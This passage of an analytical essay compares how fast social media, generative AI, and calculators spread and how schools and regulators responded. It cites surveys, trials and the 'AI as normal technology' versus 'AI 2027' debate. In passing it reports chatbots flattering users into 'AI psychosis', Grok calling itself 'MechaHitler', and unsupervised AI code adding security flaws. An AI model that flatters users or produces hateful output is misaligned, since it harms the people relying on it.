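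Legal obstacles added to the delay. The states sued in 2023, but their case did not come to trial until August 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), a federal appeals court that month dismissed an appeal in which Meta relied on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for users' posts. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of the changes in the settlement would have been hard to obtain through legislation. In Australia, with bipartisan support, one state premier's plan became a national law and took effect in less than two years. Both countries had access to the international research, so differences in politics and law probably explain much of the gap between them.

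The role of politics and profit is a good reason not to blame the delay on the pace of adoption. But if a profitable industry can hold off a response for a decade, slow spread is not enough to produce one. Politics and profit also can't explain the whole delay, because independent researchers were late too, even though they had data from the colleges.

If the harms of social media are tiny, the response to them was not late. In that case, though, more than 20 countries have adopted or proposed restrictions partly to prevent an injury to mental health that hardly exists, and the public has drawn the wrong lesson from two decades of experience. Some of these laws would still have a purpose, since they also aim at bullying and sexual predators.

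It is harder to say whether faster adoption would have made things worse. If social media had reached most Americans in two years, the industry would have become powerful sooner, and researchers would have had even less time to compare users with non-users. But a sudden change in teenagers' mental health might have been easier to notice and trace to its cause.

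## Generative AI since 2022 and the dispute over its speed

Researchers disagree about whether generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has spread quickly, even though they often cite the same surveys. It reached nearly half of American adults less than two years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Social media took about six years to go from 5 per cent of American adults to half. This difference seems to refute the claim that AI is spreading at the pace of earlier tools.

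### How many people use it

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the comparison misleading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Social networks are of little use until friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently had about 200 million users a year later. If so, its growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about 8 million, as one would expect if many people had rushed to try it out of curiosity.

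Surveys give a better picture because they measure the share of a population that uses the technology. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They first estimated that about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI in August 2024, and their current series gives 45 per cent for that month. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* reports 54.6 per cent, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports 62 per cent by May 2026. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 45 per cent in May 2026.

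To compare this with earlier technologies, we can fit a logistic curve to the figures of 45 and 62 per cent. If everyone eventually uses generative AI, the growth rate r is about 0.39, and use takes about 11 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. If use levels off at 80 per cent, that rise takes about 8 years, as it did for social media. Neither curve fits the early period, because they put use at a tenth of its final level in 2019 and 2020 respectively, before ChatGPT existed. Use actually rose from very little to 45 per cent in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's release, and then by only 17 percentage points in the next 21.

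Generative AI almost skipped the slow early part of the S-curve, which normally gives schools and legislatures some warning. Nearly half of adults were using it less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Since then, its use has grown at an ordinary pace.

The early survey results attracted attention because they suggested that people were adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer. About 40 per cent of adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers had reached 20 per cent after three years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. They think AI adoption may even have been much slower than PC adoption, depending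 on the measure. They give no figures for the hours people spent on early computers, so this is only a possibility. The difference in price is a good reason not to treat quick adoption as proof of great value, but it doesn't give the public any more time to adapt.

Gallup's polls of employees also suggest a quick start. The share who used AI in their work rose from 21 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Computer use among American workers took about thirteen years to show a similar rise. However, only 28 per cent of the employees polled used AI at least a few times a week, including 13 per cent who used it daily.

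### Firms and a changed question

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. At the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

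The U.S. Census Bureau then began to ask about AI "in any business function", as its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. Under the new wording, the share was 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Much of the large jump between the old series and the new one in late 2025 comes from the change in wording.

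Short-term movements have misled people too. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the older series that seemed to show large companies using AI less. The programmer Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen steadily since February and averaged 40.7 per cent in the latest six surveys.

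Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of people who work for a firm that uses it is well above the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use around the end of 2025 at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Use also varies widely by industry. In early May 2026, nearly 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 per cent in retail.

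Researchers who ask different people get much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs put the figure at 86 per cent among graduates of its programme for American small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The choice of respondent can even reverse a comparison between countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead. Following the answers to one question over time is therefore safer than comparing figures from different surveys.

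### How much of the work it does

The August 2024 survey can support either side of the dispute over speed. About 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, which suggests rapid adoption, but most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of work hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites these results to show that adoption is slower than the headlines suggested.

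The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports what later waves of the survey found:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved by it | 1.6% | 2.2% |

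The share of assisted hours starts above the top of the original range, so the economists must have calculated it differently. It has risen by about half. If users work average hours, dividing the second row by the first shows that generative AI assisted about 14.5 per cent of a weekly user's hours in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2026, or 5.8 and 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. The number of weekly users grew by 39 per cent, so about three-quarters of the growth in the share came from new users and only a quarter from heavier use.

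The time saved per weekly user has hardly changed, at a little over two hours a week. Experienced users may have begun to save more time while newcomers pulled down the average. Respondents also estimate their own savings, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

In its account of the survey, Equitable Growth calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are ones where at least half of the workers who do them use AI for them. Even in the occupations with the highest adoption, workers use it for different parts of the job. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that they learn by experience and that use will deepen.

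In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The lack of reported effect so far could be the dip in a productivity J-curve, or AI may not be very useful to most firms.

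Among the small businesses in Goldman Sachs's survey, only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. These owners are not typical of American business, but their answers suggest that AI use can become almost universal in a group before most of its members have written rules for it.

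### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but slow to transform the economy, because each stage of the process has its own obstacles:

| Stage | What has to happen | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers develop a technique, such as the large language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
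| Products | Developers turn the technique into something people can use | Products have to work reliably in the real world, and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten |
| Early adoption | People begin to use the product | Users must change their habits and learn to avoid its risks |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and governments reorganise around it | Change often requires many parties to act together, or new laws |

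They illustrate the product stage by comparing the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve by repeatedly practising and learning from the data they collect. AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Cars took more than two decades because developers could let them into harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier conditions. High test scores are a poor guide to such obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge and leaves out much of what lawyers do.

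Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest uptake where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise patients whose sepsis a doctor had already noticed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the FDA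 enforce further caution.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* disputes claims that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed, on the grounds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not show how many of them use it, for how long, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

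### The buffer that internet users had

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from earlier technologies in one important way. They used to think the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami was just a cognitive bias, but now think they were wrong.

They compare generative AI with the internet of the 1990s. When people first heard about the internet, many could not afford a computer, so they tried it at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. Once they had their own connection, they did not use it much because it was slow and expensive and there were few websites. As prices fell, connections got faster and more websites appeared, people used the internet more and learned to use it productively and safely. This gradual deployment spared them from constantly deciding whether to adopt something new.

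AI users have no such buffer, because a new capability reaches everyone at once on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor think that losing the buffer has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, and that it mainly explains why diffusion feels so much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much this concession matters to the hope that the public will learn to handle AI as it learned to handle the internet. People on dial-up connections could make their early mistakes while there was little they could do online. Someone who first opens a chatbot today has no more experience than the first ChatGPT users had, but gets a far more capable system. Organisations can still take decades to change, but their slowness doesn't give individual users time to practise.

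According to the guide, some effects of ordinary AI use have already taken most observers by surprise, including AI companions and harms such as "AI psychosis" from chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them too readily. But AI had not manipulated elections as many people had predicted.

### The case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses humans. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the two studied the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption. It cites the social network X, whose chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly withdrew Grok, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it for facts.

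The forecasters also argue that chatbots bypass the institutions that slowed earlier systems. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train staff, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing a question. The forecasters cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

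Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey with very different figures for doctors. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is so wide that the two surveys probably counted different things or asked different kinds of doctor.

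More recent data partly support each side. In the Census survey that ended in early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 per cent of all businesses, so the sector as a whole is not behind. But that figure covers any business function, including billing and scheduling. Equitable Growth reports that the survey of workers found less use than expected where records are sensitive or mistakes have serious consequences. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8 per cent used AI, compared with the 61 per cent that a standard prediction based on their tasks gave. People who prescribe treatments also used AI for that task less than predicted.

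It seems that institutions are slow to give AI an official role in dangerous work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, while individuals there use it when they like. Clinic staff can start using a general-purpose chatbot even more easily than they could the Therac-25, because nobody there has to buy or install it. Official caution therefore protects patients less than a record of approved tools would suggest.

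The forecasters are mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and their argument doesn't depend on most firms or workers adopting AI. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products and, as reports on Anthropic show, already use them internally. If these companies can automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project expects within two to ten years, their systems could soon far exceed human ability. The companies could then use these systems to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

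Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important obstacles are outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them. Someone still has to test a drug on patients, and society will not permit unlimited experiments on people. The AI Futures Project replies that future systems may learn faster and from much less data. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that self-driving cars needed reflect how inefficiently those systems learned. This is a good objection to treating the history of self-driving cars as a fixed limit, but it is weaker where the delay comes from a law or from a treatment that takes a year to work.

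Current adoption figures cannot settle this dispute, because they all come from systems that people must fit into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves itself. They also do not apply the argument about slow diffusion to misuse. In a May 2026 essay on their website, they observe that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

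### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, many of which depend on the idea of "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and at lower cost.

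Before strong AGI, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build new workflows. They also expect that automating one part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, since people will still have to do the other parts. But both sides agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

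They disagree about how likely that is. The three forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will produce it in a laboratory, because building it will require long experience in the real world, which will limit the pace.

The agreement undermines the common argument that advanced AI is no cause for worry because computers spread slowly. The best-known defenders of the comparison with electricity and the internet do not extend it to very capable AI that arrives soon. Anyone making the argument must therefore also show that such AI will not arrive within a decade or so, which adoption figures for today's chatbots cannot establish.

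Both sides also agree that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is unsolved, and that no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical. They generally favour AI spreading through the economy, partly because people will learn about its strengths and weaknesses by using it. But they warn that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. The public cannot learn by using a system that a company has not released.

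They agreed in the statement that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but this already looks doubtful. In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues wrote that evidence was mounting that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. They were commenting on Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917, and they criticised Google for not releasing the code or the records that others would need to check the claim.

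### Software development

Programmers have adopted AI more fully than people in almost any other profession. They face few regulatory barriers, and their tools have advanced quickly from autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, to agents that carry out whole assignments. If better AI can overcome the obstacles to its usefulness, the first signs should appear in programming.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users of the same period might have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed. Adopting all three generations of tools had these combined effects:

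| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

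Demirer and his colleagues explain the pattern with the idea of a weak link. Other developers must still review the code, and someone must decide when a product is ready. The economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula is:

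output = (0.5 × A^(-3) + 0.5 × H^(-3))^(-1/3)

A is the work AI contributes and H is human effort. The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is 1 - 1/0.25 = -3. When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A then raises output by 21 per cent, but increasing A without limit raises it by only 26 per cent, because people cannot review the code any faster.

The study is limited because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, although the economists found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and their matches. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

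In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use these results to support their general view. They compare an eightfold increase in lines of code with the 30 per cent rise in releases. In the study, the eightfold increase comes from agents that work alongside the developer, and those agents raised releases by only 20 per cent, so the gap is wider than they say.

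They describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and then testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has mainly compressed the middle layer. Earlier studies had found that developers spent 9 to 61 per cent of their time coding, which left at least 39 per cent for other work.

The employment figures fit this account. Employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that it would be growing about 3 percentage points a year faster without AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, although companies may be under-reporting automation's role.

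Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that better AI will not remove the two outer layers. The evidence shows only that people are the bottleneck with present tools, and the formula limits AI's contribution only as long as people must do the rest of the work. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether future systems will write code that needs less review, or take over later stages themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that review is needed partly because today's AI is unreliable, and developers are trying to make it more reliable.

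Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the technical barriers fall, society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. The speed of diffusion is therefore partly a political choice, and a company under pressure from competitors may prefer to skip human review. One study they cite found that code changes made by AI with almost no supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. They regard such careless use as unusual, but say nobody has good data on whether it is becoming more common in high-stakes work.

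## Chatbots in schools

Schools offer the closest comparison between AI and an earlier tool. In the 1970s many parents and teachers feared that children with calculators would never learn arithmetic, much as many now fear that children with chatbots will not learn to write or reason. But students have adopted chatbots faster than earlier students adopted calculators, and the companies that make chatbots keep changing them.

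### How fast students started using them

The best-documented case is Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey sent to all 2,760 students there between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 739 who began it, 634 got far enough to be included. Weighted to match the college's mix of majors, their answers showed that 82.5 per cent of students used generative AI for academic work. The share who had done so rose from under 10 per cent before the spring of 2023 to more than 80 per cent by the autumn of 2024.

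A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, takes a little over two years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Iowa's farmers took about twice as long to switch to hybrid corn. Contractor and Reyes contrast Middlebury's experience with the usual S-curve, but their figures fit one, because use must level off soon if more than four-fifths of students are already users.

Only about a quarter of Middlebury's students answered the survey, and they had to remember when they started using AI. The total also includes students who hardly use it. Of all students, 23.5 per cent used it a few times a semester, while 36.8 per cent used it at least a few times a week. Still, the student newspaper's own survey in spring 2025 put use at 85.2 per cent, and a survey of Harvard undergraduates a year earlier found 87.5 per cent. Among Middlebury's users, 80.3 per cent asked AI to explain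 concepts and 23.5 per cent had it write essays, though some may not have wanted to admit to having it write essays.

The evidence on schoolchildren is less direct. The Times Leader commentary *Setting guidelines for using AI in the classroom* cites recent polls in which 73 per cent of respondents said that children already used AI for schoolwork, and 75 per cent of parents supported a pause on AI in schools. It does not identify the polls, and adults may not know whether children use AI for schoolwork.

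### Bans, reversals and new bans

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that by May, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and that in August the head of the Los Angeles schools said he was considering a more permissive policy. New York changed its position in about four months, whereas the College Board took about a decade to go from banning calculators in its calculus exam to requiring them.

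New York City Public Schools issued guidance on AI for educators on 24 March 2026. It set no limits by grade, according to Taitt, in *No AI until high school*. Parents' groups campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council signed a letter asking the city to stop expanding AI in classrooms. On 2 September the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade (aged about thirteen). NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) gives the terms:

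- The moratorium applies to nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the school system's enrolment, with exceptions for some pupils, such as those who need AI because of a disability.
- Up to 50,000 high school students may use one of five approved products under a trained teacher's supervision. One of these, the reading tool Quill, has a limit of 15 minutes a week.
- All high school students can take two 45-minute lessons on AI and its risks.
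- No pupil of any age may use a companion chatbot.

Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but Taitt reports that they may not use it to grade work or write special education plans. The city announced no change to examinations.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on student devices in every grade while it develops a policy, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). At least 37 states have issued guidance on AI, but there is no consensus on how schools should teach pupils about it. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that districts are asking for more resources to introduce the technology safely. From the 1970s onwards, teachers asked for similar help with calculators.

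State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former teacher, supported New York's moratorium, saying "we took too long to respond" to social media and smartphones. So at least some politicians are applying what they learned from one technology to the next. But Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the decision a "knee-jerk reaction" in Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). He argued that children from better-off families would learn to use AI at home and poorer children would fall behind.

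A school's ban does not cover the family computer, although rules may still influence students outside class. At Middlebury, 52.5 per cent of students said they would probably use AI if there were no restrictions, compared with 13.4 per cent under a ban. These answers are hypothetical, but Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Carvajal and colleagues in which a ban reduced intended use by 28.9 percentage points. Some Middlebury students complained that bans put honest students at a disadvantage because others secretly use AI anyway.

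### When the search engine becomes a chatbot

A ban is hard to enforce even on school computers. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because companies are adding it to products that schools already use.

Google supplies many American schools with laptops, search and classroom software. In August 2026 it said it had turned on its chatbot, Gemini, for many pupils using Google Classroom. After New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums, it partly reversed itself, saying in November that it would turn off Gemini and all its search tools by default in schools. Administrators could turn them back on, but could not have search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", according to WFTV's *As Google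 threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to offer schools search and AI separately.

By mid-November, Los Angeles had used another company's filter to remove Google's AI summaries from pupils' search results. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools* (2026) notes that this may be temporary. New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, called Google's policy "an ultimatum" and said the city would look at other options. Los Angeles's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". Large districts clearly have some power over their suppliers, but they are using it to get back the search without AI summaries that they had a few years ago.

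### What students learn with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes also ran a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They worked in computer labs that were grouped in pairs, and students in one randomly chosen lab of each pair could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

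On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. The difference was about a third of a question (effect size 0.28). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (effect size 0.21), and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. These gains are modest, but they suggest that using a chatbot doesn't necessarily leave students knowing less.

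One of teachers' main worries is that a student at home can use AI to finish an essay in five minutes and then stop studying. Contractor and Reyes deliberately measured how much students learn in a fixed time, so their trial did not test this. On average, both groups studied for the same time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

How students used AI seemed to matter. Those who used it as a tutor still had an advantage a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the first day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students without AI. However, students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who had AI write for them were also only 9 per cent of AI users, probably about seven people.

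A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in Turkish high school mathematics classes is better evidence that a chatbot's design matters, because the researchers controlled which version students received. One version was an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. When the chatbots were taken away, students who had practised with the ordinary one did worse than students who had practised without AI, but the hints largely prevented this loss. Adults can have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI.

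The newest meta-analysis covers only mathematics. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, update their results every two months, and the November 2026 version combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.32 to 0.72. This is similar to the 0.55 that an earlier meta-analysis found for digital media in mathematics education, so chatbots do not look like a revolution in mathematics teaching, at least so far. The effect depends heavily on the teacher's role:

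| How students used generative AI | Studies | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In addition to a teacher's instruction | 27 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| On its own, with no teacher in either group | 8 | 0.21 | -0.11 to 0.55 |
| In place of a teacher | 4 | 0.09 | -0.35 to 0.52 |

The effects also vary widely from study to study, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.42. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.52, about one intervention in nine would lower students' scores. The Turkish result is therefore compatible with a good average effect.

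The average itself has weaknesses. Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign students at random, and only three tested them again after a delay. Strohmaier and colleagues examine 13 characteristics of the studies, but not whether students could use AI during the final test. Hembree's analysis was so useful to worried parents because it made this distinction for calculators. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) suggests that access to AI during the test could help explain why results vary so much in programming courses. Its average effect across ten studies was only 0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

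Other reviews have proved unreliable. In 2025, Wang and Fan published a highly cited meta-analysis that reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days later, other researchers reanalysed the data and found substantial publication bias, meaning studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026. In another recent meta-analysis, by Boolzen and colleagues, the average effect across science, technology, engineering and mathematics falls to 0.076 after correcting for this bias. Strohmaier and colleagues find little sign of such bias in their own studies, but their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

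Mamdani justified the moratorium partly by saying that he had yet to see a study, apart from research sponsored by AI companies, showing that AI benefits children in elementary or middle school (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Strohmaier and colleagues include 12 studies of children of primary age or younger, with an average effect of 0.83, so he was wrong unless AI companies paid for all the favourable ones. A better-supported objection is that the studies are mostly short and seldom show whether the benefits last.

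### "A calculator for words"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". He recalls people saying that schools had to ban calculators because children would cheat on their homework, and that mathematical education would be over if nobody needed to work out a sine by hand. Voinea and colleagues quote him as saying, "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". He added that AI was a more extreme version of the same thing, with more extreme benefits.

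Chatbots resemble calculators in two ways. Students had both before their schools had a policy on them, and the results of both depend on how teachers use them. Calculators helped most in courses designed around them, and chatbots have helped most when used alongside a teacher.

Voinea and colleagues accept this much but think the comparison misses an important difference. They divide work with a tool into three stages: framing the problem, transforming the inputs, and interpreting the result. When friends split a restaurant bill, a calculator can add and divide, but someone has to know which numbers to enter, why to divide, and what the answer means. A chatbot can do all three stages. Students have more to check because its answer may be wrong even if the question was good, but they have less reason to think they need to check it because the fluent prose looks finished.

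In Boston University's *Stop Comparing ChatGPT to Calculators!*, an early owner of an HP-35 calculator recalls that some of his engineering professors banned it from tests, while others asked students for the equations they would need instead of the numerical answer. The second approach worked because the calculator could not choose the equations. A chatbot can, so although he does not use the example to make this point, it suggests that a teacher who sets higher-level work, as Altman recommends, may find that the chatbot can do that too.

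Teachers would then have to assess the student's reasoning more directly. Voinea and colleagues suggest asking students to explain in a short plan how the chatbot influenced their approach, to record how they checked at least one of its claims, and to discuss the essay after handing it in. This seems sensible, but it takes far more of a teacher's time than deciding which calculators to allow in an exam.

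Voinea and colleagues are less convincing about the evidence. They conclude that chatbots probably have similar kinds of effects to earlier technologies, with greater opportunities and greater risks. They rely partly on four meta-analyses with generally positive results, but the journal that published one of them, by Wang and Fan, retracted it after their own article came out.

The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro makes a broader attack on the comparison. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, gives five objections:

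1. Calculators do not invent facts or try to persuade anyone.
2. They did not require poorly paid workers to sift through traumatic material, or data centres that compete with people for water.
3. They do not weaken people's independence by offering to make their everyday decisions.
4. They do not favour mainstream English over other varieties.
5. They do one kind of task, while a chatbot can also be a companion, a therapist or a "boyfriend".

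The second objection is a reason to regulate AI companies, but has little to do with whether schools can adapt. The fifth matters more to schools than it may seem. Children did not become emotionally attached to calculators, and New York bans companion chatbots even in the high schools where it permits other AI. Rodriguez Louro also argues that calling AI a neutral tool suits the companies, because a neutral tool needs no audits or accountability. That is a good reason to be suspicious when Altman compares AI to calculators, but it does not show that he is wrong.

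### Fast arrival or constant change?

The speed at which chatbots spread can explain only part of the difficulty schools have had with them. Most American children got access to a calculator within about five years, and schools then needed another fifteen or so to work out what to do. If chatbots had taken five years to spread instead of two, most schools would still have been late in deciding how to handle them.

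Research on chatbots in schools dates quickly because the chatbots keep changing. Strohmaier and colleagues mention a review published in February 2025 that discussed ChatGPT's limitations in mathematics, most of which no longer applied to newer versions. Strohmaier and colleagues cannot yet tell whether newer models teach better than older ones. If chatbots had arrived just as fast but stayed as they were in early 2023, schools could have learned what they did badly and designed assignments accordingly, and studies from that year would still be a good guide.

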